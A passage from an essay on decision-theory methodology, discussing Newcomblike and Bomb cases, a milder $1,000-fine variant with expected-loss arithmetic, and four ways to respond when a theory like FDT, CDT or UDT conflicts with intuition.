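Decision theorists can't simply stop using strange cases, because the theories agree on most everyday problems, and those alone give us little reason to prefer one theory to another. A theory that claims to cover all choices should cover unlikely ones, as a theory of motion should cover a frictionless surface.

Some Newcomblike problems are realistic. In a review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, Jack Spencer says that these might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

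We can also make an extreme case milder to see whether the intuition persists. Suppose the left box in Bomb contains a $1,000 fine instead of a bomb, Right still costs $100, and the predictor is right 95% of the time. Someone who takes Left whatever she sees has an expected loss of 0.05 × $1,000 = $50. Someone who takes Right when she sees the fine, and Left otherwise, has an expected loss of 0.95 × $100 = $95. Always taking Left is again the better policy, even though anyone who sees the fine can save $900 by taking Right.

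A person who would take Right in both versions probably does so because she knows what she would lose by taking each box. If she would take Left here but not in Bomb, her intuition about Bomb comes more from the horror of burning or from doubts about the odds. That would make the intuition weaker evidence against evaluating acts by the best policy.

### Four responses to a mismatch

When a theory and an intuition still disagree after this kind of checking, one can reject the intuition, revise the formula, narrow the theory's scope or re-describe the case.

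Rejecting the intuition requires explaining why people would have it even if it were false. The explanation should also predict when they will stop having it. Greene and colleagues' explanation of one-boxing does this to some extent, since it implies that people will switch when they notice that their choice can't affect the money. Inconvenience isn't enough reason to reject an intuition, and neither is the strangeness of the case, unless one is equally willing to discard the strange cases that support one's own theory.

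Revising a formula is easiest to justify when it fails by its own standard, as UDT1 did with the numbered copies. Wei Dai's correction also applies to problems other than the one that prompted it. By contrast, adding "unless the box contains a bomb" to FDT would give the right verdict without a reason for it, and would not change FDT's verdict in the version with a $1,000 fine.

To narrow the theory's scope, one must be able to draw a boundary without knowing where the theory does badly. The boundary also must not exempt too much, and Meacham objected to the simplest form of the Binding Principle on this ground. Even if the boundary is well motivated, someone who faces a problem outside it still has to choose, without the theory's help.

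Re-describing the case is legitimate if the new description is true of the case as stated. *How to not do decision theory backwards* summarises the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's argument that an agent deliberating in front of the boxes is finding out what she had decided all along. If so, even CDT recommends taking one box. Spohn supports this description in the right way, by defending it as a plausible account of deliberation and not merely because it gives the popular answer. But it is harder to believe of someone who first hears about the boxes after the predictor has left, and who seems to be making up her mind on the spot.
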